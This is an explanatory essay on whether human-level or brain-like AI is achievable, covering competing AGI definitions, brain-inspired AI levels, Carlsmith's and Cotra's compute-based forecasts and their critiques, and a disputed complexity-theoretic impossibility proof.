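# Whether brain-like or human-level AI is a realistic goal, and how China's ambitions for it are assessed

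## What "brain-like" and "human-level" mean, and which claims are in dispute

Human-level AI is AI that matches people on most or all cognitive tasks, including reasoning, learning, planning and using language. Brain-inspired AI takes ideas from what the brain can do or how it works. Researchers have argued for decades over whether a machine can reach human level and whether it must resemble a brain to do so.

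China has funded brain-inspired AI since the 2010s, and its plan for 2026–2030 includes exploring paths to *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能), which translators render as either "artificial general intelligence" or "general-purpose AI". How realistic such a goal is depends on what would count as reaching it, and the definitions in use differ enough to move the expected date by decades.

### Definitions of human-level AI

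Many researchers and most companies use the term "artificial general intelligence", or AGI. Mark Gubrud, a physicist, used it in 1997 for systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed and that could replace human intelligence in almost any operation. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Shane Legg, later a co-founder of the laboratory DeepMind, coined the term again in 2001 without knowing of Gubrud's paper. Most later definitions have dropped Gubrud's comparison with the brain but kept some test of performance.

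Some of these tests cover only mental abilities. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult as its standard. It divides cognition into ten abilities, following a theory that psychologists built from a century of human test results, and gives each ability 10% of the total score. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. Stronger models have appeared since, so these totals are out of date, but GPT-5's scores on individual abilities are still informative. It earned full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to go on learning from recent experience. The test deliberately leaves out motor skills. It also does not measure the specialised know-how that employers pay for, so the paper distinguishes human-level AI from "economy-level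 AI".

Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind also list ten faculties, but not the same ten. They treat social cognition as a separate faculty, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues include understanding other people's mental states among five reasoning skills. Burnell and colleagues propose giving the same tasks to an AI system and a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, then reporting the share of those people the system beats in each faculty, with no total score. A system above the median on all ten would match an average person, and one at the 99th percentile on all ten would match almost anyone in the sample. In ordinary speech, people might call either system "human-level". Nobody can yet produce such a profile reliably because existing tests have large gaps in social cognition, attention, learning and metacognition (a system's knowledge of its own thinking).

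Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its tools, and they concede that the intelligence attributed to a model then depends on the software around it. That software can make a large difference. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which a system must work out the goals and rules of unfamiliar environments. With an adapter that preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next, it scored 99.9%, according to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026).

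Other definitions compare AI with people doing paid work. OpenAI's 2018 charter, quoted by Caporal (2026) in *Big companies are starting to mention smarter-than-human AI in their filings*, refers to "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The Forecasting Research Institute gave its panel a stricter definition in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). A commercial system would have to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Definitions can differ widely in the percentile they require. In Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI", summarised in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), a general system is "Competent" at the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "Expert" at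 the 90th and "Virtuoso" at the 99th. In November 2026, the newsletter One Useful Thing applied a looser standard in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*: parity with most human experts on most intellectual tasks that can be done with a computer. It concluded that Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" met this standard, which, as the newsletter points out, leaves out dealing with other people, handling the physical world and most actual jobs.

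In a survey of AI researchers run by AI Impacts, forecasts differed by decades depending on how the question was worded. AI Impacts asks about "high-level machine intelligence", which means AI that can accomplish every task, unaided, better and more cheaply than human workers. It also asks about "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could do the same for any occupation. In the December 2024 round, with 1,580 respondents in the analysis, the year by which researchers gave even odds was 2042 for every task and 2098 for every occupation, as the Hungarian outlet Portfolio reports in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The gap is surprising because occupations consist of tasks, and AI Impacts could not fully explain it. At 56 years, it is almost three times the 19 years by which the date for every task moved between the 2016 and 2024 rounds.

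Definitions differ most on whether they require physical skill. Embodied AI, which learns and acts through a robot or another agent in a physical or simulated environment, has lagged behind AI that works with text. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) treats physical skill as adding to a system's generality but not as required for it. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects that a definition confined to cognitive tasks is not general at all, since it leaves out even locomotion. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) points out that an AI system could become a national security concern and still not count as AGI because it cannot fold clothes or drive a car. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* argues that the definition on the forecasting site Metaculus is both too hard to meet, because it includes robotics, and too easy, because it omits the ability to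 pursue a long project.

Much public disagreement comes from this choice. In November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem, worked out with the company's model Claude. Elon Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, replied that cars still cannot drive themselves in all conditions and that no robot comes close to what an eight-year-old can do, as NDTV reports in *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026). Musk was judging by mathematics and LeCun by physical skill, so they could agree on every fact about the proof and still disagree about superintelligence.

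Two months earlier Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had said much the same about AGI after the release of GPT-6 Astra. The AGI Society notes that neither named a definition or a test. A commentary on the Chinese site Huxiu, *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), compares four definitions, based on economic value, learning efficiency, cognitive profile and the acceleration of research, and finds that applying them to that model produces conflicting results. It then argues that the model cannot be AGI, because a real AGI would have ended the argument. That does not follow, because people with different definitions would still disagree about any machine that met only some of them. *Physical AI* (2026) offers a sounder rule, treating generality as always relative to a stated scope, a standard of performance and a resource budget.

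### What "brain-inspired" covers

A neuron is a cell that receives signals from other neurons and sends its own when their combined effect is strong enough. A synapse is the junction through which one neuron acts on another, and much of learning consists of changes in synapses' strength. The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, each with up to 10,000 synapses, according to *When Brain-inspired AI Meets AGI* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023).

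An artificial neural network is a much simplified version of this arrangement. It consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs *x* by adjustable numbers, the weights *w*, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed function *f*, so that its output is *f*(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + …). The weights correspond to synapses. During training, a procedure called backpropagation compares the network's output with the desired one and works back through the layers, changing each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

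A large language model is an artificial neural network, typically with billions or trillions of weights. Developers train it to predict text, and often images and sound, then train it further to carry out tasks. Today's models use the transformer, a design that Google engineers introduced in 2017. It learns which words, or parts of words, in a sequence are relevant to one another, as Hannas, Chang and colleagues explain in *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (2025).

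Spiking neural networks are closer to biology because their units communicate by brief pulses, as neurons do, instead of by continuous values. A unit typically accumulates incoming pulses and fires once the total crosses a threshold, so the timing of the pulses carries information. Neuromorphic chips copy features of neural circuits, such as keeping memory and computation together, whereas a conventional computer moves data between the two. IBM's TrueNorth and Intel's Loihi are neuromorphic chips that run spiking networks. Zhao and colleagues report that engineers have used neuromorphic chips for image and speech recognition, robotics and autonomous vehicles.

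How many of these systems deserve the name "brain-inspired" depends on how close a likeness one requires. The clearest scheme comes from Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *China AI-Brain Research*, a report of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, which sets out three levels:

- All AI is brain-inspired in the loosest sense, since brains are where the idea of intelligence comes from.
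- "Weak" brain-inspired AI reproduces abilities of the brain, such as telling an object from its background or reasoning about causes. Whether the program has anything in common with the neural process is irrelevant.
- "Strong" brain-inspired AI starts from a mathematical description of the neural processes that produce a behaviour and runs that description on a computer to obtain the behaviour.

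"Strong" brain-inspired AI is different from "strong AI," which philosophers and engineers have long used to mean a machine equal to a human being. The CSET report warns against confusing the two, but notes that some researchers think "strong" brain-inspired AI is a precondition for AGI.

The levels are also hard to tell apart in practice. Zhao and colleagues count the transformer's attention mechanism as brain-inspired because people also attend to some inputs and filter out others. Under the CSET scheme, that is a "weak" likeness at most. Hannas and colleagues quote an estimate that a brain neuron gets only 5% to 10% of its input from the preceding layer and the rest from its neighbours and neurons further along, while an artificial network learns almost entirely from the preceding layer.

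An AI system can be brain-like or human-level without being both. The AGI Society reports that GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human in the environments of ARC-AGI-3. That makes it competitive with people at this task, though it may fall short of human-level AI under other definitions. It belongs to a family of language models that copy no particular circuit in the brain. These networks grow by adding units, layers and connections, and they lack the brain's variety of cell types and its modular structure.

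The opposite case would be a whole-brain emulation of the roundworm C. elegans, meaning a simulation of its nervous system detailed enough to reproduce its behaviour. The worm has exactly 302 neurons, and biologists have its complete connectome, a map of the connections between them. The emulation would be "strong" brain-inspired AI without any qualification, but it would have the intelligence of a worm.

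Even for the worm, a connectome does not suffice to predict behaviour, because a wiring diagram limits what a brain can compute without determining it. Larger brains also take far more mapping. The CSET report cites a 2020 fly connectome with some 25,000 neurons, but Zhao and colleagues put the number in a fruit fly's brain at around 100,000, so that map can have covered only part of it. When the CSET report appeared, nobody had a full connectome of a human brain or expected one soon.

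### Four claims that call for different evidence

People who argue about human-level AI often treat four separate claims as one: that it is possible in principle, that a given approach leads to it, that it will arrive by a given date, and that a given country will achieve it first. Someone can accept one of these claims and still doubt the next.

Whether human-level AI is possible in principle is a question for philosophy, mathematics and the theory of computation. The main evidence that it is possible is the human brain, a physical system that already has general intelligence. Someone who thinks no machine could match it has to name something brains have that machines cannot have, or prove that the task exceeds any feasible computation. The claim that a digital computer can match the brain by learning from data is narrower, and the brain's existence does not prove it. Formal arguments against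 human-level AI are usually about this narrower claim. Rising test scores are weak evidence, since scores can improve for years and then level off below the human level. Building a machine that met a strict definition of human-level AI would prove that it is possible, but the failure of a research programme would not prove that it is impossible.

The best evidence about a given route comes from systems that follow it: how their performance changes as developers enlarge or refine them, and which failures persist. Hannas and colleagues report (2025) that Huang Tiejun, the founder of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, names three routes: models built on big data and computing power, embodied models that learn by trial and reward, and emulation of the brain. Zhao and colleagues point out that GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters to GPT-2's 1.5 billion, did better on a range of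 language tasks, and they compare this with the greater abilities of animals with larger brains. The comparison supports the view that scale helps, but it does not show how far this route can lead. In the scores of Hendrycks and colleagues, the total more than doubled from GPT-4 to GPT-5 while long-term memory storage stayed at zero. That is a reason to doubt that growth alone would fix this deficit, though adding a separate memory to a language model might.

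Claims about when human-level AI will arrive need support from trends in capability and the resources behind it, base rates (how often similar things have turned out a given way in the past), and forecasts from people whose record can be checked. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts separately whether and when AGI, as it defines the term, will arrive. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and a median date of 2050 if that happens. Together these imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050, less than the 50% that the date alone suggests. In the same survey, conducted in April and May 2026, the experts' median forecast was that by the end of the year the best AI model would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. On May 8, before the survey closed, the evaluation organisation METR published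 a figure of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Most of the progress the experts expected by the end of the year had already happened, so their longer-range forecasts may also underestimate the pace of progress, although software tasks are a small part of what the institute's definition of AGI covers.

Judging which country is likely to reach human-level AI first requires comparing countries' access to chips, money and researchers, what their laboratories have built, and how reliably their governments carry out plans. A declared goal is good evidence of what officials mean to fund, weaker evidence that the money will produce results, and almost no evidence about whether human-level AI is possible. The 2020 CSET report treated these questions separately, judging China's effort to be genuine but finding no indication that a breakthrough to AGI was imminent.

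## Forecasting human-level AI from the brain's computing power

The human brain is the one system everyone agrees has general intelligence, so forecasters have used it to estimate how much computing power human-level AI would need. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil estimated how many calculations a brain performs and predicted when computers would match it. Both knew that a fast enough computer would still need the right software.

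In 2020 two researchers at Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, tried to improve on earlier estimates. Joseph Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, estimated the computing power needed to run a system as capable as the brain. Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train one and when someone could afford to do so.

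Both measure computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division. FLOP/s is the number of these per second. The quantities are so large that only the powers of ten matter (10¹⁵ is a one followed by fifteen zeros).

### How much computation a brain performs

Carlsmith's main method starts from the signals between neurons. When a neuron fires, an electrical pulse called a spike travels to its synapses, and at each one it pushes the receiving neuron towards firing or away from it. Multiplying the number of these events per second by the arithmetic needed to imitate each one gives the cost of running the brain. Carlsmith rounds the number of neurons to 100 billion. If each has 10,000 synapses and fires once a second, and one FLOP is enough for each spike at each synapse, then:

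10¹¹ neurons × 10⁴ synapses × 1 spike per second × 1 FLOP = 10¹⁵ FLOP/s

All of these factors except the number of neurons are very uncertain. With 1,000 synapses per neuron and one spike every ten seconds, the product falls to 10¹³. With 10,000 synapses, one spike a second and 100 FLOP per spike at each synapse, it rises to 10¹⁷. These ends of Carlsmith's range differ by a factor of 10,000.

Some earlier estimates assumed that neurons fire about 100 spikes per second. Carlsmith thinks this is far too high because each spike uses energy, and he cites a 2003 calculation that an average of only 1.8 per second would use more than the whole brain normally consumes. Recordings can overstate the rate because electrodes tend to pick up the most active cells.

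One FLOP per spike is enough if a spike at a synapse only adds a fixed amount, the synapse's weight, to the receiving neuron's voltage. The actual effect rises and fades over about 20 milliseconds, and computing that takes 40 FLOP by one published estimate. Carlsmith's upper figure of 100 covers this and leaves a margin for mechanisms he may have missed.

Working out when a neuron fires may take as much computation as simulating all its synapses. The brain has thousands of times fewer neurons than synapses, but a simulation may have to update every neuron a thousand times a second, whether or not any spikes arrive. A simple spiking model of the whole brain takes about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. The Hodgkin-Huxley equations, which describe the currents through a neuron's membrane, take about 10¹⁷, but Carlsmith considers them more detailed than necessary. In a 2020 experiment, researchers trained a deep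 neural network to reproduce the behaviour of a detailed model of a cortical cell. Running a network of that size for every neuron would take about 10²¹ FLOP/s.

Experiments cannot yet settle how much of this detail matters, because nobody can record all the inputs to a neuron in a living brain, and nobody knows what task most circuits perform. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and found that their views depended a lot on where they put the burden of proof. Some wanted evidence that simple models needed more detail, while others started from the brain's full complexity and wanted evidence that any of it could be left out.

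Estimates that scale up from part of the brain are no more precise. Carlsmith's shorter account, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, applies this approach to the retina. Moravec estimated that the retina performs 10⁹ calculations per second, which implies 10¹² to 10¹⁵ for the whole brain. Neural networks that predict the retina's output more accurately need far more computation, and scaling them up gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰. Physics also sets a rough upper limit. Erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, so a brain running on about 20 watts can erase at most around 10²² bits per second.

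Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software, and that there is less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed. He estimates how much computing power would be enough, which may be well above the minimum. He compares this to counting the bricks in an old bridge, since that many bricks can make a bridge but a better design might use fewer.

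By this estimate, some computers already performed enough operations per second. Japan's Fugaku supercomputer, which cost about $1 billion, could perform about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s in 2020, hundreds of times Carlsmith's best guess for the brain. Carlsmith warns that speed alone does not show such a machine could do the brain's work, because it would also need enough memory and fast enough access to it. It would also need the right software, which nobody had.

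### From the brain to a training requirement

Training can produce software that nobody knows how to write by hand, so the cost of training is a rough estimate of what it would cost to obtain that software. Cotra tried to estimate this cost for "transformative AI", meaning AI that affects the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. Because this definition is based on effects rather than abilities, her forecast applies to human-level AI only if a model with roughly human abilities would have such an effect.

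She considered six ways of using biology to estimate the training computation required with the algorithms of 2020. She called them biological anchors and gave each a weight according to how plausible she found it. The research organisation Epoch AI lists the results in *Grokking Bioanchors* (2022):

| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Median training FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
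| Neural network, short horizon | A network as powerful as the brain, with feedback within minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same, with feedback after minutes to days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same, with feedback after days to decades | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Genome | A network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Evolution | All the computation in nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

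The remaining 10% covers the possibility that all six estimates are far too low.

The lifetime and evolution anchors count computation directly. For evolution, Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ of our ancestors were alive at any time and that the average one had the computing power of a nematode worm. The count leaves out the computation needed to simulate the animals' environment, which repeating evolution on a computer would also require.

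The neural network anchors, which carry 65% of the weight, start from a model that uses about as much computation per "subjective second" as a brain. A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second, or three to four words of text. The training cost is then:

training FLOP = FLOP per subjective second × subjective seconds per data point × number of data points

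The number of data points comes from scaling laws, which are measured relationships between a network's size, its training data and its performance. Cotra called the subjective seconds per data point the "effective horizon length", meaning how much data it takes to tell whether a change to the model has made it better or worse. This may be one second for a task like guessing the next word, but it could be months for managing a long project. Cotra considered horizons from one second to a billion seconds, or about 32 years, and named horizon length as her largest source of uncertainty.

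The genome anchor uses the same formula with far fewer parameters and a horizon of several years, on the idea that training resembles evolution's search for a good genome. The analogy is weak because a trained network has to store what it has learned, while a genome contains nothing a person learns after conception.

### From a requirement to a date

To turn these requirements into dates, Cotra projected three trends. Better algorithms would halve the computation required every two to three years, up to a limit that depended on the anchor. The price of computation would halve every 2.5 years until it had fallen a millionfold, which would take about fifty years. Spending on the largest training run would rise rapidly until 2025, then double every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the world's largest economy.

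For each year, the projected budget and price of computation determine how much computation a project could buy. The probability of affording transformative AI by that year is the weighted share of the anchor estimates that fall below this amount. This probability was about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, with a median of 2052. Cotra rounded the median to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. When she released the draft in *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), she warned that the estimates were "very much in flux". In 2022 she moved her own median to 2040.

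### What it means to pass the lifetime anchor

Thirty years is roughly 10⁹ seconds, so a brain that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s uses about 10²⁴ FLOP by adulthood. *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"* (2021) explains that Cotra started from this number. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI has since trained GPT-4 with about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 20 times that number, and that xAI trained Grok 4, released in 2025, with about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 500 times that number.

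GPT-4 was far from human-level by most definitions, including that of Hendrycks and colleagues. If a human brain performs 10²⁴ FLOP over a lifetime, training the algorithms of the early 2020s with that much compute did not produce an adult's intelligence. But given Carlsmith's range for the brain, the lifetime figure could be anywhere from 10²² to 10²⁶ FLOP. GPT-4's training compute falls inside that range, and only Grok 4's is clearly above it.

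The most likely explanation is that brains learn more from less data. Someone who read without a break for thirty years, at three or four words a second, would get through three or four billion words, while developers train large language models on trillions. An algorithm as efficient as the brain's might therefore reach human level with 10²⁴ FLOP. Models trained with more than that show that computation alone is not enough, but they are not evidence against this possibility.

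Cotra expected this. She gave the lifetime anchor a weight of only 5% and raised its median to 10²⁸, 20 times Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4. One reason was that engineers' first attempts are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts. Another was that the lower figures implied a substantial chance that AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, had already used enough computation for transformative AI. If so little computation were enough, somebody would probably have built transformative AI already.

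### Yudkowsky's objection and Karnofsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rejected the method in his 2021 essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. He argued that brains and computers use resources so differently that knowing how much one needs is almost no help in estimating how much the other needs. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict human-level AI for the year in which engineers first supplied a computer with 20 watts. He considered counting FLOP no better, because researchers would sooner or later find methods that used computation differently, making an estimate based on the algorithms of 2020 worthless.

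He did offer a rough biological comparison, according to the wiki page *Bio Anchors*. He thought the right anchor for training lay somewhere between evolution, which finds good designs by blind chance, and childhood, in which an intelligent system learns as much as it can from its experience. He expected new methods to move AI towards the childhood end and reduce the computing power needed to train it. He therefore expected transformative AI earlier than Cotra did, though he gave no date.

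Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021) that the report was a tool for thinking about timelines and had never been presented as a complete forecast. In Cold Takes' *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he accepted most of the weaknesses that critics had named but defended the method as a way to set limits. He argued that if training one enormous model by brute force would produce transformative AI, the date when somebody can afford to do it is a rough upper limit on when such AI will arrive. Any cleverer method would only make it arrive sooner.

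This reply answers only part of the objection. Yudkowsky thought the discovery of better methods would be fatal to the forecast, but the forecast would still provide an upper limit. That limit holds only if brute force would eventually work, as Cotra assumed. If no feasible amount of training on the available data could produce transformative AI, cheaper computing would not help. Her model allows for this only through the 10% probability she reserved for requirements beyond all six anchors.

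### How the forecast looks in 2026

Six years on, most of the criticism concerns Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress, which neither Yudkowsky nor Karnofsky gave much attention. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander writes that Cotra was right about the importance of computing power and close on spending and prices, but badly underestimated algorithmic progress. She had expected training to become about 30% more efficient each year. Later estimates from Epoch AI put the gain at about 200%, which means the computation needed for a given result falls to about a third each year.

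Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on a study of image classifiers, which found that the computation needed to match the 2012 program AlexNet halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers could not work on it as directly as on a benchmark. But matching AlexNet had become an easy task with few gains left to find, and algorithms for the hardest tasks have improved much faster. Cotra wrote in her report that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other part of the model.

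Effective compute combines the amount of computation with the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. Alexander reports that it has grown about 10.7-fold a year, whereas Cotra's model implied 3.6-fold. Training GPT-3, the most advanced model of 2020, took roughly 10²³ FLOP, and the median for the medium-horizon anchor is 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP. Closing that gap would take about 21 years at a steady 3.6-fold a year but about 11 years at 10.7-fold, which brings the date forward from the early 2040s to about 2031. A fuller recalculation that Alexander cites, using an updated version of Cotra's model, gives 2030.

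Faster algorithmic progress also changes the comparison with Grok 4, because Cotra stated her requirements in terms of 2020 algorithms. If training efficiency tripled every year from 2020 to 2025, Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP was equivalent to about 10²⁹ FLOP in 2020, well above her adjusted lifetime anchor of 10²⁸. At the rate she had assumed, it was equivalent to only about 2 × 10²⁷. Both figures are far below the short-horizon anchor of 10³².

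Some critics had noticed the weakness early. The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist complained that Cotra's elaborate model depended on one or two numbers she had barely researched. He mainly objected to her assumption that computation would keep getting cheaper, which has held up so far, but he also mentioned algorithmic progress. Two years after the report, Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research argued that the model was overconfident because it used single values for such rates instead of ranges. Ranges would have given more weight to early dates. In the model, the chance of timelines as short as today's typical forecast was below 10%.

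Alexander is less critical of the anchors themselves. He says that the extreme ones roughly cancel out, and that keeping only the anchor for a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days would barely change the result. He also thinks Yudkowsky was right to expect transformative AI before 2050, although the change of methods that Yudkowsky predicted has not happened.

Transformative AI does not yet exist, so these assessments judge an old forecast by newer ones. Alexander says a date in the 2050s is no longer plausible, but the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel still gave 2050 in the spring of 2026, for a demanding definition of AGI. The record since 2020 has tested the Cotra model's predictions of how much effective compute developers will have, but not its estimate of how much they need to build transformative AI.

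Newer models estimate the threshold from the performance of AI systems. AI Futures, a forecasting group, uses METR's measurements of how long a coding task AI can complete to estimate the effective compute needed for an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This estimate is based on direct evidence about AI, which studying the brain cannot provide, but it also assumes that success at ever longer coding tasks leads to an Automated Coder.

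### What the brain proves

The brain is proof that general intelligence is physically possible, even if all of these dates are wrong. If a computer can reproduce the activity that the brain's performance depends on, then a program with human-level intelligence is possible. Carlsmith's estimates suggest that existing computers can probably perform enough operations per second to run such a program, though memory could still be a limit.

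Philosophers have disputed the step from brain to computer. Carlsmith takes it for granted and notes that the assumption is common among scientists, though not universal. The philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose argued against it using Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic has true statements it cannot prove. They argued that people can see these statements are true, so human minds are not such systems. The usual reply is that people can see this only if they know the system is consistent, and nobody has shown that they could know this about a system as complicated as a mind. Others have suggested that the brain relies on quantum effects. That would increase the computing power an ordinary computer needs, but a quantum computer might still be enough.

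Even if that step is granted, the proof shows only that a suitable program exists, not that anyone can find it. The best reason to think a search can succeed is that evolution found such a program without understanding what it was doing. But we could only have observed a planet where evolution had succeeded, so its success here does not show how often such a search works. A child also builds on what evolution provided and learns through a body and from other people, whereas a language model starts from random weights and learns mostly from text. Since no brain came about that way, the brain cannot show whether this procedure leads to human-level AI.

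## A claimed proof that human-level AI cannot be learned from data, and the test results since

Most developers who aim at human-level AI train programs on records of what people have written, said and done. In 2024 a group of cognitive scientists and computer scientists claimed to have proved that this cannot work in practice (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*). They accept that thinking is a form of computation and that a program with a human mind's abilities is therefore possible in principle, but they claim that nobody could find such a program in a realistic amount of time, whatever the learning method.

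### The learning problem

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who collects pairs consisting of a situation *s* and a behaviour *b* that a person might show in it. Strings of ones and zeros represent both. The length of the situation string, *n*, measures how complicated the situation is. Out of all possible behaviours *B*, some set *B*ₛ counts as human-like in situation *s*. The engineer has to find a program *A*, small enough to fit in the available memory, that satisfies:

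Pr[*A*(*s*) is in *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ| / |*B*| + ε(*n*)

The left side is the probability that the program responds to a randomly drawn situation as a person might. The fraction on the right is the probability of doing so by picking a behaviour at random. If there are eight possible behaviours and people might show two of them, random picking succeeds 25% of the time, and the program only has to do slightly better. The margin ε may shrink as situations become more complicated, though no faster than 1/*n*ᵈ for some fixed *d*. The engineer may sometimes fail, as long as the probability of success follows the same rule.

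Van Rooij and colleagues call this task "AI-by-Learning". Its conditions are generous: the data contain no errors, a suitable program is sure to exist, and the engineer may use any learning method, including ones not yet invented. Real engineers have none of these advantages, so the researchers argue that if the idealised task is infeasible, the real one must be too.

### What "intractable" means

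A problem is tractable if some algorithm solves every case of it in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the input, such as *n*² or *n*³. It is intractable if no such algorithm exists. The difference is enormous even for small inputs. Suppose that *n* yes-or-no features describe a situation, so that there are 2ⁿ possible situations, and that a computer performs a billion steps per second:

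| Features (*n*) | Possible situations (2ⁿ) | Time to examine them all | Time for *n*³ steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | A millionth of a second | A millionth of a second |
| 20 | About a million | A thousandth of a second | 8 millionths of a second |
| 60 | About 10¹⁸ | 37 years | 0.2 thousandths of a second |
| 100 | About 10³⁰ | 40 trillion years | A thousandth of a second |

A learner does not need to see every possible situation, so a huge number of them does not by itself make learning intractable. For example, if the right answer is "yes" whenever the third feature is present, a handful of examples may be enough to discover the rule. A proof that a learning problem is intractable has to show that no shortcut works in every case.

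### The proof in outline

Van Rooij and colleagues use a reduction, a standard technique in computer science. They show that a fast method for AI-by-Learning would also give a fast method for another problem that is known to have none.

The other problem, "Perfect-vs-Chance", does not involve human behaviour. The solver receives random samples, each consisting of a string *x* and a single bit *y*, and must decide which of two cases holds, given that one of them does. Either some efficient program of at most a given size predicts *y* from *x* perfectly, or no such program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that telling the two cases apart is intractable, even though they are very different.

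The reduction then runs as follows:

1. Suppose that some learning method solves AI-by-Learning in a reasonable time.
2. Give it the samples from Perfect-vs-Chance, treating each *x* as a situation and each *y* as the behaviour.
3. Test the program it produces on new samples. Repeat the whole process many times and keep the best program.
4. If the best program clearly beats a coin toss, a perfect program must exist, because in the other case nothing could beat a coin toss. If it does not, there is almost certainly no perfect program, because the learning method would very probably have found something better than chance.

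The number of repetitions stays manageable, so this procedure would solve Perfect-vs-Chance in a reasonable time. Hirahara showed that this is impossible, so the supposed learning method cannot exist.

The paper concludes from this that any system built in the next few decades is "astronomically unlikely" to resemble a human mind, or even one coherent part of it such as language or reasoning. It calls existing systems "decoys" that go wrong in exponentially many situations, and says people overlook the errors because they do not test strictly enough. It also argues that building the mind piece by piece would not help. If engineers could model each ability separately and then join the models, they would have a feasible way to build the whole, which the theorem rules out.

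### Whose behaviour is the data?

The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy found a gap between the proof and these conclusions. In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), he points out that the original paper uses one symbol for two different distributions. Where the paper introduces the problem, the symbol stands for the distribution of human behaviour, meaning how likely people are to meet each situation and respond to it in each way. In the proof, it stands for any distribution from which a computer can efficiently draw samples.

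The second step of the reduction depends on this switch. That step gives the learning method samples from Perfect-vs-Chance, which nobody has shown to resemble human behaviour. A method might learn human behaviour very well and still fail on those samples, without any contradiction. The proof therefore shows that no feasible method can learn every pattern that a computer can efficiently generate. Computer scientists have known since the 1980s that some patterns are easy to compute but infeasible to learn.

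Guerzhoy illustrates the problem by replacing human behaviour with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would show that no program can feasibly learn to classify those photographs, yet a neural network learned to do so in 2012. The proof would also imply that learning to tell dark images from bright ones is intractable, although that even simpler task is plainly learnable.

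Van Rooij and colleagues confuse a class of problems with one member of it. A worst-case result shows only that at least one problem in the class is hard. Guerzhoy compares this with the well-known logic puzzle of deciding whether a set of conditions can all be true together. The general puzzle is intractable, as far as anyone knows, but a computer can solve it quickly if each condition involves only two statements. To show that human behaviour belongs among the hard cases, van Rooij and colleagues would need a mathematical description of that behaviour, which nobody has.

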